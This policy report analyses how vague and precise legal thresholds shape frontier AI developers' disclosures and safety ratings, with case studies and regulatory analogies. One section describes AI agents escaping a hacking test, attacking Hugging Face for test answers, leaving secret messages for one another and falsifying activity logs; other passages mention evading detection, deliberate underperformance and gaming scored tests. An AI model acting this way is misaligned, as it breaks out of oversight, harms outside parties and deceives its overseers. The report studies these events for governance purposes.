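Suppose that before testing, a company thinks there is a 20% chance that its model is dangerous. Every dangerous model would pass the company's capability tests, but so would 30% of the others. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous rises to about 45%. The model then solves none of the challenges set by outside testers. If that would happen with one in five dangerous models and with all the others, the chance falls to about 14%. Under a "not shown" rule, the model never gets the higher rating. Under a "cannot rule out" rule, it has that rating throughout, which is sensible if, with a dangerous model, the safeguards would prevent harm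 worth more than seven times their cost.

OpenAI applied the "cannot rule out" rule to GPT-5.3-Codex's hacking ability, which led to restrictions on customers. It set the monitor for dangerous hacking requests to catch as many as possible, and on a deliberately difficult set of examples, about three-quarters of the model responses the monitor flagged did not belong in the dangerous categories. Users who often do sensitive security work also have to verify their identity. If the model falls short of High, these restrictions block legitimate uses, much as lenders turned away sound borrowers near the 43% limit. They count as over-compliance in this report only if OpenAI adopted them to stay clear of a legal line, and the practice is older than the law.

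### Missing reports and cautious ratings in 2025

No US state law on frontier models was in force in 2025, and the EU could not yet fine developers of general-purpose models. Companies had made only voluntary promises. In July 2023, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and four others promised the White House they would publish reports on significant new models more powerful than the existing industry frontier. Each company decided which of its own models qualified.

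In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1, a model aimed mainly at programmers, without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" and so would not get a separate card. When OpenAI added the model to ChatGPT a month later, Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, argued that it did not surpass the intelligence of o3, which had a card. This is a fair argument about risk, since a weaker model probably adds little danger to what is already available, but it is a poorer argument for not publishing a card. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 two days before it published o3's card, so early users had a report on neither model.

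Google had used a different label a few weeks earlier. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, Google's term for a system card, and told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental". Within days anyone could use the model in Google's chatbot app, and a short card followed in mid-April. Neither "experimental" nor "not a frontier model" changed what a model could do or who could use it, so both labels resemble reframing. However, the companies were avoiding only a promise, and there was no fine for breaking it.

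xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 with no card at all. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to the company, said that xAI had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but xAI did not publish results until late August. Among Chinese developers, DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 with a technical paper that contained no results on dangerous abilities. The version that the journal *Nature* published in September added a safety evaluation, so in DeepSeek's case scientific publishing, with no regulator involved, coincided with fuller disclosure.

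Some developers became more cautious in the same period. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards, which it calls AI Safety Level 3, to Claude Opus 4. The company could no longer rule out, as it had for earlier models, that the model could significantly help someone with basic scientific training make a biological or chemical weapon, though it had not established this. In July OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High for biology, and it has done the same with later models, including GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It rated that model below High for hacking but predicted that its models would soon cross that threshold.

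The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard led by researchers at Stanford University, rates developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in the December 2025 edition.

| Developer | 2025 score |
|---|---|
| IBM | 95 |
| Anthropic | 46 |
| Google | 41 |
| OpenAI | 35 |
| DeepSeek | 32 |
| Alibaba | 26 |
| xAI | 14 |

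The index covers training data, computing power and use of the models as well as safety tests, so a company can score badly and still be fairly thorough in reporting dangerous abilities. The 2025 edition introduced new indicators and assessed some companies for the first time, which may account for part of the fall in scores. California's fines cannot explain the fall, which came before them.

### Two standards of proof for GPT-5.3-Codex

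In February 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex High for hacking, which started a dispute about which safeguards followed from the rating. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rulebook for dangerous capabilities, links a High hacking rating to tighter security and protections against misuse by customers. The dispute was about additional safeguards for models that OpenAI uses heavily inside its own business. These guard against harmful behavior by the model itself, such as deceiving its developers or sabotaging their research.

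OpenAI told the Midas Project that these safeguards apply only to a model that also has long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods, which GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated. This reading has some logic, since a model that cannot sustain a long plan is less able to carry out sabotage. But OpenAI explained it only in the system card, published with the model, where it conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

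Nolan reported that Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote on X that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong about the April 2025 version, listed these safeguards among the consequences of a High hacking rating, but added the word "probably". At least one careful reader therefore leaned towards the Midas Project's interpretation, but was unsure of it, before California had passed its law.

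The evidence on autonomy was also thin. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test for it and relied on proxies, such as a benchmark of command-line tasks, and the judgment of its own experts. The Midas Project pointed out that a less advanced OpenAI model had already led global rankings for completing tasks autonomously. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tested GPT-5.3-Codex before release, found that it made progress on difficult hacking problems after tens of hours of analysis. Government experts may have guided that work, so it does not prove that the model could have kept going alone, but it makes that possibility harder to rule out with confidence.

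OpenAI used two standards of proof for the same model. It applied the rating for hacking because it could not rule out the ability, but it did not apply the safeguards for autonomy because nobody had shown that ability. If OpenAI had used the "cannot rule out" standard for both, it would have needed the extra safeguards under its own reading of the framework. It was already monitoring internal use of the model, but only after the fact, and it conceded that this monitoring would not adequately contain the risks of that use.

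This episode seems better described as reframing than as over-compliance, because the model and its risks stayed the same while OpenAI explained its own rule in a way that removed a duty. But an honest clarification of a badly drafted sentence would look the same from outside. Telling the two apart would require drafts or internal messages from before the release.

### A second framework and the missing tiers

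On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it now designates as its framework under California's law. The document also serves as the public summary of OpenAI's safety plans under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the older Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go further than the law requires.

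OpenAI's new framework covers four risks: hacking; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It describes tiers from one to three for a model's abilities. According to Nolan and Forlini, OpenAI then assigned no tiers in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September, and instead rated the models under the Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project counted at least three violations of California's law that year. OpenAI maintains that it complied and said the new framework explains how its practices align with particular legal requirements.

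OpenAI has a better defence than the accusation suggests, because the text qualifies its commitments. The company promises to estimate risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and to publish details in system cards "or in other reporting". It defines no tiers for harmful manipulation because it considers research on that risk too immature. A state lawyer would therefore have to show that tiers were appropriate and practicable for these models and that OpenAI had not reported them elsewhere, which is much harder than showing that a system card omits them.

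How much readers lost depends on the risk. For hacking, the second tier repeats most of the older framework's definition of High, and the third tier closely matches its definition of Critical, the highest rating. Anyone who knows that OpenAI rated Astra Critical can infer that it belongs in tier three. For loss of control, the Midas Project says that the Preparedness Framework has no assessment, so readers have no older rating from which to infer the tier. A model reaches the second tier for loss of control if, among other things, it can reliably avoid detection across a variety of tests. By publishing that tier, the company would have told the public that its monitoring might fail.

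OpenAI may have left out the tier for that reason, which would be a case of reduced transparency. It may also have thought the tiers too experimental to use, since it warns in the framework that those for loss of control may change substantially. The public record does not establish the reason, although the framework would have let OpenAI publish a provisional tier with that warning.

The two frameworks also make different promises, and it is unclear which ones the law can enforce. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises to halt development of a model that reaches Critical until it has specified suitable safeguards. In the newer framework, it promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels. If only the newer document counts as the framework under California's law, only the more flexible promise is binding.

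OpenAI may have had ordinary reasons to write separate documents. California and the EU define their categories partly by computing power, and the EU's code covers manipulation, which the Preparedness Framework does not track. OpenAI also states that the two frameworks "together describe" its practices, which might help a court hold it to both. Still, this is the only case here in which the law plainly changed how a developer organised its promises, because OpenAI wrote the second framework for legal purposes. It is unknown whether OpenAI did so to escape the stricter promises.

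### An attack below the reporting threshold

In July 2026 OpenAI had to apply its unclear wording to a real emergency. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model were taking a hacking test inside a closed environment, and OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safety filters for the test. The agents broke out, reached the internet and attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face to get the test answers. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July without naming the source, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

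California requires developers to report a "critical safety incident". Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, testified at a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. A spokesperson for the agency later said that the law is not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

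In July, Arnold and Llerena (2026) had reached a similar but less certain conclusion in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. The attack caused no injury or catastrophic damage, so only the last of the law's four kinds of incident, a model deceiving its developer, could apply, and that kind has three conditions.

- **Deception.** The agents had bypassed their restrictions, but in July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether they had tried to hide it.
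- **Circumstances.** The deception must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. OpenAI had designed this test to measure hacking, and an attack on a real company was no part of the plan, so the condition is arguably met.
- **Catastrophic risk.** The incident must show a "materially increased" risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest condition to satisfy, because the attack did limited financial damage and is a long way from mass injury.

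Within weeks, new evidence on the first condition looked much more like deception. In late August, METR and Redwood Research, two research groups that OpenAI had allowed to investigate, reported that the agents had left secret messages for one another and falsified parts of their activity logs. The third condition remains a matter of judgment, so the agency may still be right, but Snow gave his answer before the investigators had published. Arnold and Llerena's main criticism of the law is that a developer must already know whether an incident shows deception or greater risk before it has to report anything, although reports are meant to help the state find that out.

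The investigators also worked under limits. OpenAI let them examine 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular behaviour in May. They agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. In a letter to the company of 9 September (Blumenthal, 2026), Senator Richard Blumenthal complained about reports of such restrictions and reports that GPT-6 Astra was harder to audit than its predecessors. These limits reduced transparency in an unusually visible way, since outsiders know which questions the investigators could not ask. However, OpenAI had no legal duty to let them in, and the most damaging details about the attack come from their report.

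*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days, and that none of the incidents triggered California's law. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan found it "unclear" whether any company was complying with the law. Outsiders face the same difficulty under New York City's hiring law, where an employer's silence may mean either that it broke the law or that it had no duty to disclose. California can at least ask companies for records, as its attorney general did when he opened an investigation.

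### When a model becomes "Critical"

The attack also raised the question of whether OpenAI's models had reached its Critical threshold for hacking. A model meets that threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from only a general goal. Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* that Calvin and Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, both thought the July models appeared to qualify. The models had operated on their own for days and used several unknown flaws in sequence.

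Johnston also saw how OpenAI could disagree, since the phrase "of all severity levels" might require a model to break into the core of an operating system, which the agents may not have done. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's question about the rating, but promised a technical report once it had finished its review. GPT-5.6 remained at High, although the models had acted independently over several days, which undermined OpenAI's argument about long-range autonomy for GPT-5.3-Codex. Johnston asked where the safeguards were now.

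OpenAI was more cautious with its next model, Astra. On 7 August, after tests and expert assessments over the previous few days, it announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in the model, which was still in development (OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). By 1 September, after further tests, it believed that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so (OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, 2026). It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September with what it described as significantly stronger protections (OpenAI's *Safety overview*, 2026).

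OpenAI rated Astra Critical on suspicion, gathered evidence and then confirmed the rating, which is how a precautionary threshold should work. The case gives little support to the idea that developers will do anything to avoid the most serious category. But the Critical category was not very demanding for OpenAI. The company had promised to halt development only until it had *specified* safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, and it decides for itself what those safeguards are. Its April 2025 framework had left them to be defined later. Only 27 days passed between the first warning and the launch. Developers can more easily admit that a model has crossed a threshold when they set the consequences themselves than when a regulator does, so Astra's rating is weak evidence of how candid OpenAI would be under a law with fixed duties for Critical models.

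### A stronger law and a lawsuit

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law it had once opposed. It was the first major AI developer to ask for changes, according to Constantin. The company wants the law's duties to cover models still in training or testing, and wants developers to monitor these models for serious incidents, including conduct that could get past an outside organisation's security and put its confidential data at risk.

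This definition drops the conditions about deception and catastrophic risk, and it would almost certainly have covered the attack on Hugging Face. California's attorney general says that swarms of OpenAI's agents also gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI, which the definition would leave out because those systems don't belong to a third party. It might also leave out an agent that takes over a public website without reading anything confidential. Reuters tied OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which the present law did not cover either.

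OpenAI's interest in a stronger law may be partly competitive. Arnold and Llerena observe that companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that keep quiet. A mandatory rule would put every large developer in the same position, which would benefit OpenAI because it had just disclosed a great deal. In September the company went further and called for mandatory national rules based on what models can do (Lehane, 2026, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). We can't infer much about unclear categories from either request, since a company can want a wider rule without wanting a more precise one. Singer and colleagues argue that the state must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

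California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. It alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards while testing models it knew were dangerous, missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack, and misled the public with assurances about secure testing. It also alleges that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give the state detailed information about all of those incidents. *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026) reports that OpenAI says it has improved safety since the summer. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

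California's AI safety law lists reportable incidents, and the state's own agency read that list as excluding the attack. The lawsuit instead relies on laws against "unfair" business practices and "public nuisance", terms so much broader that a developer cannot work out in advance which tests they forbid. The attack has therefore led to a large case under these two laws, despite falling below the safety law's threshold. The suit gives developers reasons to test more safely, which is its aim, but they may also make fewer safety promises because the state is using OpenAI's past promises as evidence. Withholding information would also be risky, since the state objects to what OpenAI withheld.

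### Which practices came before the penalties

If unclear law and heavy fines cause these practices, the practices should begin or become much more common when the fines begin. California's law took effect in January 2026, and the European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026.

| Practice | Early example | Could a regulator fine the developer for it then? |
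|---|---|---|
| Higher rating because the developer cannot rule out a danger | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | No |
| A label that removes the need for a report | Google, "experimental", March 2025 | No |
| Late or missing test results | xAI, Grok 4, July 2025 | No |
| A separate framework for legal duties | OpenAI, May 2026 | Yes, in California |

Over-compliance does not explain the precautionary ratings well. Anthropic and OpenAI adopted them when no regulator could punish a low rating, and neither California nor the EU has since set a level of hacking ability that a developer must call High or Critical. Concern about misuse, or about the company's reputation after a disaster, explains them better. OpenAI first warned about Astra five days after the Commission's power to fine began, but this was also less than three weeks after OpenAI admitted to the Hugging Face attack, and new test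 results had arrived that week.

Reframing also predates the penalties. When developers used the labels of 2025, their promises were voluntary, and breaking one risked only bad publicity. California has since made this kind of reframing harder for its largest developers, because a computing threshold now determines whether a model counts as a frontier model, even if the company calls it "experimental". The argument has moved to terms that the company still controls, such as "in conjunction with" and "where appropriate and practicable". This shift would be expected if developers look for the least clear part of a rule, but two disputes at a single company are a small sample.

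Missing information is the hardest of the three to assign to a cause. Companies published late and incomplete reports in 2025, probably because of competition and the speed of releases. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a related argument that investors and suppliers of computing power will not tolerate safety commitments that reduce returns. These pressures continued after January 2026, so gaps in later system cards may have the same commercial causes. The law may also have added a legal motive. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a duty to report arises only from a risk assessment, and nothing sets a minimum standard for the assessment, a company benefits from assessing less.

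The card for GPT-5.3-Codex, published a month after California's law took effect, points the other way. OpenAI reported failures as well as successes, including six complete methods that hired testers found for defeating one of its main safeguards and another that the UK's AI Security Institute developed in about ten hours. It also drew attention to the ambiguous sentence that its critics later used against it. A company mainly trying to hide evidence from a regulator would probably have left out some of this. One card cannot show a trend. A better test would compare the results each developer published for similar models before and after January 2026, and would include developers the law does not cover, such as those in China, to estimate how disclosure would have changed without it.

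## Ways of drawing the line and what each costs

OpenAI's disputes in 2026 depended on phrases such as "where appropriate and practicable", so an obvious remedy is to replace vague words with numbers. This reduces over-compliance because a firm can check which side of the line it is on, but the firm can also see how little it has to change to fall outside the category. Other designs keep the wording vague and reduce the consequences of misjudging it, or require firms to explain their position.

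| Design | What it reduces | What it can make worse |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp numerical line | Over-compliance | Reframing just below the line |
| Presumption that a firm can rebut | Reframing | Doubt for firms below the line |
| Advance ruling | Over-compliance | Delay |
| Safe harbour | Over-compliance inside the harbour | Withdrawal from lawful activity outside it |
| Fine that starts low and rises | Over-compliance | Under-compliance |
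| Protection for self-reports | Reduced transparency | Under-compliance, if the protection is too broad |
| Statement of why a product is out of scope | Null compliance | Paperwork for firms that the law does not cover |
| Outside audit | Under-compliance, reduced transparency | Cost, especially for small firms |

### Firms that stay just below a number

When a duty begins at a known size, firms near that size have a reason to stay below it. Economists call the resulting cluster of firms just below the threshold *bunching*. Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2022), in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, measured bunching at three public float thresholds for companies on US stock exchanges. Public float is the market value of the shares that outside investors hold.

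| Threshold | Years studied | What firms below it avoided | Largest firm that would shrink to fit | Rise in that firm's debt ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25 million | 1994–2007 | Fuller disclosure | $27 million | 5.6 points |
| $75 million | 2003–2007 | An outside audit of internal controls, and faster filing | $95 million | 10.8 points |
| $700 million | 2012–2018 | Several disclosure and audit duties, for newly listed firms | $838 million | 7.3 points |

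The number of firms dropped sharply just above each threshold. It did not drop this way in years when the threshold was not in force, or around numbers with no legal meaning, so the rules very likely caused the drop.

These firms invested about as much as before, but paid out more to shareholders and borrowed to make up the difference. Firms just below a threshold were also more likely to release bad news in the second quarter of their financial year, when companies calculate their float, but not in the third. This fits the definition of reframing, since the same business ends up under lighter rules. Investors also learned less, as annual reports from firms using the $25 million exemption were 27% smaller than those of comparable firms.

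The distortion affected only firms fairly close to a threshold. In the later journal version, Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2024) estimate that complying with the rules costs firms near the thresholds 1.2% to 1.8% of their market value. Ewens told Columbia Business School that firms will eventually cross a threshold because they aim to grow.

### Chips designed to fit export limits

Nvidia's chips for China are a clearer example of a product designed around a numerical threshold. In October 2022 the US restricted exports of AI chips that were both very fast and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia then made the A800, a version of its A100 chip with a slower data connection. The other main specifications were almost unchanged, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban on Chip Exports*. Nvidia said the chip met the government's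 "clear test", as Wccftech's *NVIDIA A800 Data Center GPU Accelerators Are Designed For China* reported.

CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, explains that this was legal. But the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that runs export controls, believed such chips were nearly as good for training AI models. In October 2023 it dropped the data-connection test and added a limit on performance density, which is computing power per unit of chip area. BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) says the new limit was meant to "preempt future workarounds".

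Nvidia's next designs were just under the new limits, according to specifications in the Tom's Hardware article *No, Nvidia Isn't Breaking GPU Sanctions Against China, Says Analyst*.

| Chip | Measure | Reported value | Limit | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | Total processing performance | 2,368 | 2,400 | 1.3% |
| L20 | Performance density | 3.13 | 3.2 | 2.2% |
| L2 | Total processing performance | 1,544 | 1,600 | 3.5% |

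The analyst Patrick Moorhead called the idea that Nvidia was trying to trick the government "laughable", since the chips complied with the rules. He was right about the law, but the government was worried about what Chinese companies could do with the chips. Nvidia had sold the H800, a similar adaptation of its H100, for nearly seven months before the US blocked it. The think tank IFP reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models largely on H800s and H20s.

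Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, warned in December 2023 that if a company redesigned a chip around a cut-off so that it could still do AI, she would control it "the very next day" (Fortune, 2023). She also wanted government engineers to tell companies which abilities the US meant to deny China, according to Tom's Hardware's *US govt warns that sanctions swerving GPUs will fall under their control*. That would make reframing harder, but it would also bring back an unclear line. A numerical cut-off also leaves some uncertainty if the regulator can change it at any time. The US halted H20 sales in April 2025 and reversed course three months later (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*).

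A January 2026 rule is harder to design around. It eases licensing for certain chips, including Nvidia's H200, but only if they were already on sale in the US on 13 January, according to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* (2026). A company therefore cannot qualify by making a new chip for China. The rule has had little practical testing because only a "very small quantity" of these chips had reached China by July (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026).

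The same export rules also contain an unclear line, and firms respond by over-complying. A chip factory is liable if it "has knowledge" of a violation, which includes knowing that one is likely. CSET notes that firms often go many steps beyond the text of the rules to be safe.

### Training compute

AI developers could stay below the training thresholds that trigger extra duties, which are 10^25 operations in the EU and 10^26 in California. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites four methods: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, enlarging an existing model, and using much more computing when the model answers questions. With the last method, an ability that would otherwise take 10^26 training operations might take only 10^24, because the model can make many attempts or reason for longer. The EU's threshold does not count the computing used to answer questions.

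There is little direct evidence that developers have done any of this for legal reasons. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that xAI's Grok-3 was the first model trained with more than 10^26 operations, in February 2025, and projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027. Its count includes only models whose training compute it can estimate. Training runs have grown more slowly than some people expected, but Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives a commercial reason. A run 100 times larger than an earlier one would have occupied about half of OpenAI's chips for three months, when the company needed them to serve customers and run experiments.

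The largest developers are also unlikely to bunch, because they would have to give up much more than the listed companies did. Those companies gave up at most about a fifth of their float, while a developer planning a run of 3 × 10^26 operations would have to cut it by 97% to get below the EU's line of 10^25. Developers whose planned runs are only slightly above that line have more reason to try.

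Developers keep their training compute secret, but the law does not seem to have started this. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 withheld the figure in March 2023, citing competition and safety, before either threshold was law. The secrecy still weakens the thresholds because, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), no existing regime has an independent technical way to verify reported compute or find undisclosed training runs. Regulators therefore have to trust developers, who can check for themselves which side of the line they are on.

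### A simulation of firms gaming precise rules

*When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (Xufeng He, 2026) used a simulation to test whether precise rules lead more firms to operate just inside the legal line. In each run, 80 firms repeatedly chose among seven strategies, from over-compliance to open violation, and learned which were profitable. With vague rules, 36.7% of firms ended up just inside the line, compared with 41.1% with precise, machine-readable rules. Harm to consumers also rose from 0.175 with vague rules to 0.202 with precise ones, on the model's scale.

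More audits alone did little. Harm fell to 0.177 when the regulator randomized its audit margins and also intervened at signs of harm, even if a firm had met the formal rule. These interventions accounted for most of the improvement.

The simulation is very weak evidence about real firms. It uses hand-set costs and harms for each strategy, makes the risky strategies cheaper, and assumes that firms copy each other more readily when rules are precise. The results show that these assumptions are enough to produce bunching, and the paper does not present the results as estimates of real behaviour.

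### A presumption that the firm can rebut

A regulator can discourage developers from training models to just below a compute threshold by treating the threshold as a presumption, as the EU does at 10^25 floating-point operations, and keeping the power to designate models that fall under it.

Suppose the duties would cost a developer 20 and training a smaller model to avoid them would cost 8. With a fixed line, the developer gains 12 by staying below it. If there is a 70% chance that the Commission will designate the smaller model anyway, shrinking the model avoids only 6 in duties on average, which is less than the 8 it costs, so the developer has no reason to do it. The disadvantage of letting the Commission designate smaller models is that a developer that always planned a small model faces the same 70% chance, and may prepare for duties that never apply to it.

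Musch, Borrelli and Kerrigan (2024), in *Classification of General-Purpose AI Models as General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risks*, explain that a developer can ask the Commission to reassess a designated model if new evidence shows that the risk has fallen. This gives developers a reason to test and to share good results, although they can also choose the tests that favour them.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends against drawing the line by training compute alone. Better algorithms quickly make any compute threshold out of date, and compute does not reflect how widely people use a model. The report suggests that compute works best as an easy first filter to find developers who may need closer attention.

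### Rulings in advance

Some regulators will tell a firm which category its product falls in before the product goes on sale. A US company that is unsure how the FDA would regulate a device can pay a fee and ask the agency under section 513(g) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The agency has 60 days to reply. The answer is based on the information the company supplied and does not give it permission to sell the device.

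A separate procedure covers products that could be either drugs or devices. If the FDA does not answer within 60 days, the company's own proposed classification stands, so the agency bears the consequences of its delay.

The SEC's equivalent is the no-action letter, in which staff write that they would not recommend enforcement if a firm does exactly what it has described. The letter does not bind courts, and investors can still sue. SEC staff issued the first one for a digital token in April 2019, nearly two years after the agency warned that tokens could be securities. It went to TurnKey Jet, which sold tokens for booking charter flights. Few other issuers could meet its conditions, which required the tokens to cost one dollar, work immediately and stay on the company's own platform, and barred the company from using the proceeds to build that platform.

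BIS offers a quicker procedure for chips just below its main export limits. An exporter notifies the agency, which decides within 25 days whether the sale can go ahead or needs a licence.

AI developers would need something at least as fast. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 27 days after its first warning about the model, so a 60-day wait would have more than doubled that period. Advance rulings attract mainly firms with good cases, because a firm that expects a bad answer does better not to ask. Firms can place only limited trust in rulings that the agency can withdraw, as sellers of NMN learned when the FDA reversed its position within about six months.

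### Safe harbours and checklists

A safe harbour can make lawful activity outside it seem legally risky. For example, US mortgage lenders turned away some borrowers whose debt-to-income ratios were above the safe harbour's 43% limit. A wider safe harbour would protect more lawful activity, but it would also protect riskier conduct.

Many safe harbours are checklists, and firms can sometimes game them when the conditions are test scores. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) study a regulator that sees only an AI system's outputs. They prove that a rule can deter every failing provider and keep every compliant one only if the set of failing results is closed and convex. Convexity means that a random mixture of failing systems must also fail.

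Suppose a provider must score above 60% on each of two tests. Model A scores 90% and 40%, and model B scores 40% and 90%, so both fail. If the provider sends each question to one of them at random, the combined service scores 65% on both tests and passes, although neither model has improved. Requiring an average above 70% across the two tests would stop this, because both models and the mixture average 65%. But a model that scored 100% on one test and 45% on the other would then pass, which would be bad if the second test measured something dangerous.

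### Fines that start low

Firms have less reason to stay far from an unclear line if the penalty for a slight breach is small. Calfee and Craswell show how to calculate the best fine for barely crossing it. In the earlier worked example, where the limit could be anywhere between 8 and 12, a fine for all the harm made the firm too cautious and a fine that started at zero made it too lax. If the fine starts at 20 and then rises with the extra harm, the firm chooses 10, the best level for society.

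The right starting fine depends on how unclear the limit is. If the limit could be anywhere between 2 and 18, the fine has to start at 80, because each step back does less to reduce the firm's risk. Regulators rarely know how unsure firms are, so they could not calculate the starting fine precisely, but they could set it lower where firms are roughly sure of the limit and higher where firms have little idea where it is.

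Smaller fines do not stop developers from avoiding a threshold if all the duties begin there at once. A developer whose model crosses the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold takes on a whole set of duties, and would want to avoid them even if the first fine were tiny. Legislators could spread the duties over several thresholds, but listed US companies bunched at each of the three thresholds in their rules.

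### Protecting firms that report on themselves

Several US regulators reward firms or people who report their own mistakes. Under a policy from 2000, the Environmental Protection Agency waives the punitive part of a fine if a firm finds a violation through its own audit, discloses it within 21 days and corrects it. The agency can still recover what the firm saved by breaking the rule, which keeps firms from profiting from a violation and then reporting it.

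Aviation has a similar scheme for individuals. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation to a NASA-run system within ten days can normally avoid a penalty, and the Federal Aviation Administration uses the reports for enforcement only if they concern accidents or crimes.

In US lending law, Regulation B lets a lender keep the results of a discrimination test on itself out of lawsuits and official investigations if it ran the test voluntarily and corrects what it finds. The lender loses this protection if it chooses to give the results to the public or a government agency. The rule therefore encourages lenders to test themselves but also to keep the results secret. Regulation B protects only voluntary tests, so a similar rule would not help employers under New York City's hiring law, which requires testing.

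An AI law could instead protect developers that publish test results. For example, it could stop the state from using a published result as the only proof of a violation, while letting the state act on any harm that follows. Developers would have less reason to hide bad results, but people harmed by a model might lose useful evidence.

### Statements from firms outside the line

Null compliance would largely disappear if firms had to explain why a law does not cover them. The EU already requires this of providers that claim the minor-role exception for a high-risk system. New York City could require any employer that ranks applicants with software to post how much weight it gives the ranking and each other factor. An employer that used such software and posted nothing would then be breaking the law.

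A false statement in a disclosure would be easier to prove than a misjudgment about whether software "substantially assists" a decision. The disclosure requirement should ask for specific facts, because firms tend to use general language when they can, as many privacy notices show.

The main burden falls on firms the law was never meant to regulate. Legislators also have to define a second, broader group of firms that must file. In AI this could be simple, because a developer above 10^25 operations could report its total and state that it is below California's 10^26 threshold. Few companies train models that large, and most of them would not bother to avoid such a light duty. The regulator would still need a way to check the reported total.

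### Outside auditors

Audits let someone other than the company judge whether it is on the right side of a line. The $75 million public-float threshold for listed US companies shows that firms will pay to avoid them. In official surveys cited by Ewens and colleagues, companies with a public float between $75 million and $250 million reported a median cost of $510,000 for complying with the internal-control rules, including $150,000 for the auditor. Companies may exaggerate such costs, which are clearly a burden for small firms but would be negligible for an AI developer with $500 million in revenue.

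An auditor also needs a standard to audit against. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed under a voluntary White House accord to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so they will choose their auditors before they know exactly what the auditors must check.

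Paying for an audit does not guarantee that the public sees it. Under New York's hiring law, employers withheld poor results. If a developer's safety framework promises only "appropriate" safeguards, an auditor can confirm that the developer considered what is appropriate but has little basis for finding a breach. Audits therefore work better when developers make precise promises and must publish at least a summary of the audit.

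### One disputed clause, written two ways

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, in which OpenAI tied the extra safeguards to a model's ability to work alone for long periods, offers a way to compare these designs. A sharp version of the clause might read as follows:

> The company applies the extra safeguards to a model rated High for hacking if the model completes at least half of a named set of day-long tasks without human help.

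A model that scored 45% would clearly not need the safeguards, and the Midas Project would have had nothing to dispute. But a developer that wanted to avoid the safeguards could choose how to run the test. A model that succeeds on 20% of its attempts at each task scores 20% if it gets one attempt per task, and about 59% if it gets four and needs only one success. The developer could also test an early version of the model, much as listed companies timed their bad news. The clause would have to specify the number of attempts, the tools and the version tested, and even then a model might deliberately perform badly.

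A second version uses a presumption and an outside check:

The company applies the extra safeguards to every model rated High for hacking, unless it publishes evidence that the model cannot work alone for long periods and an outside reviewer agrees.

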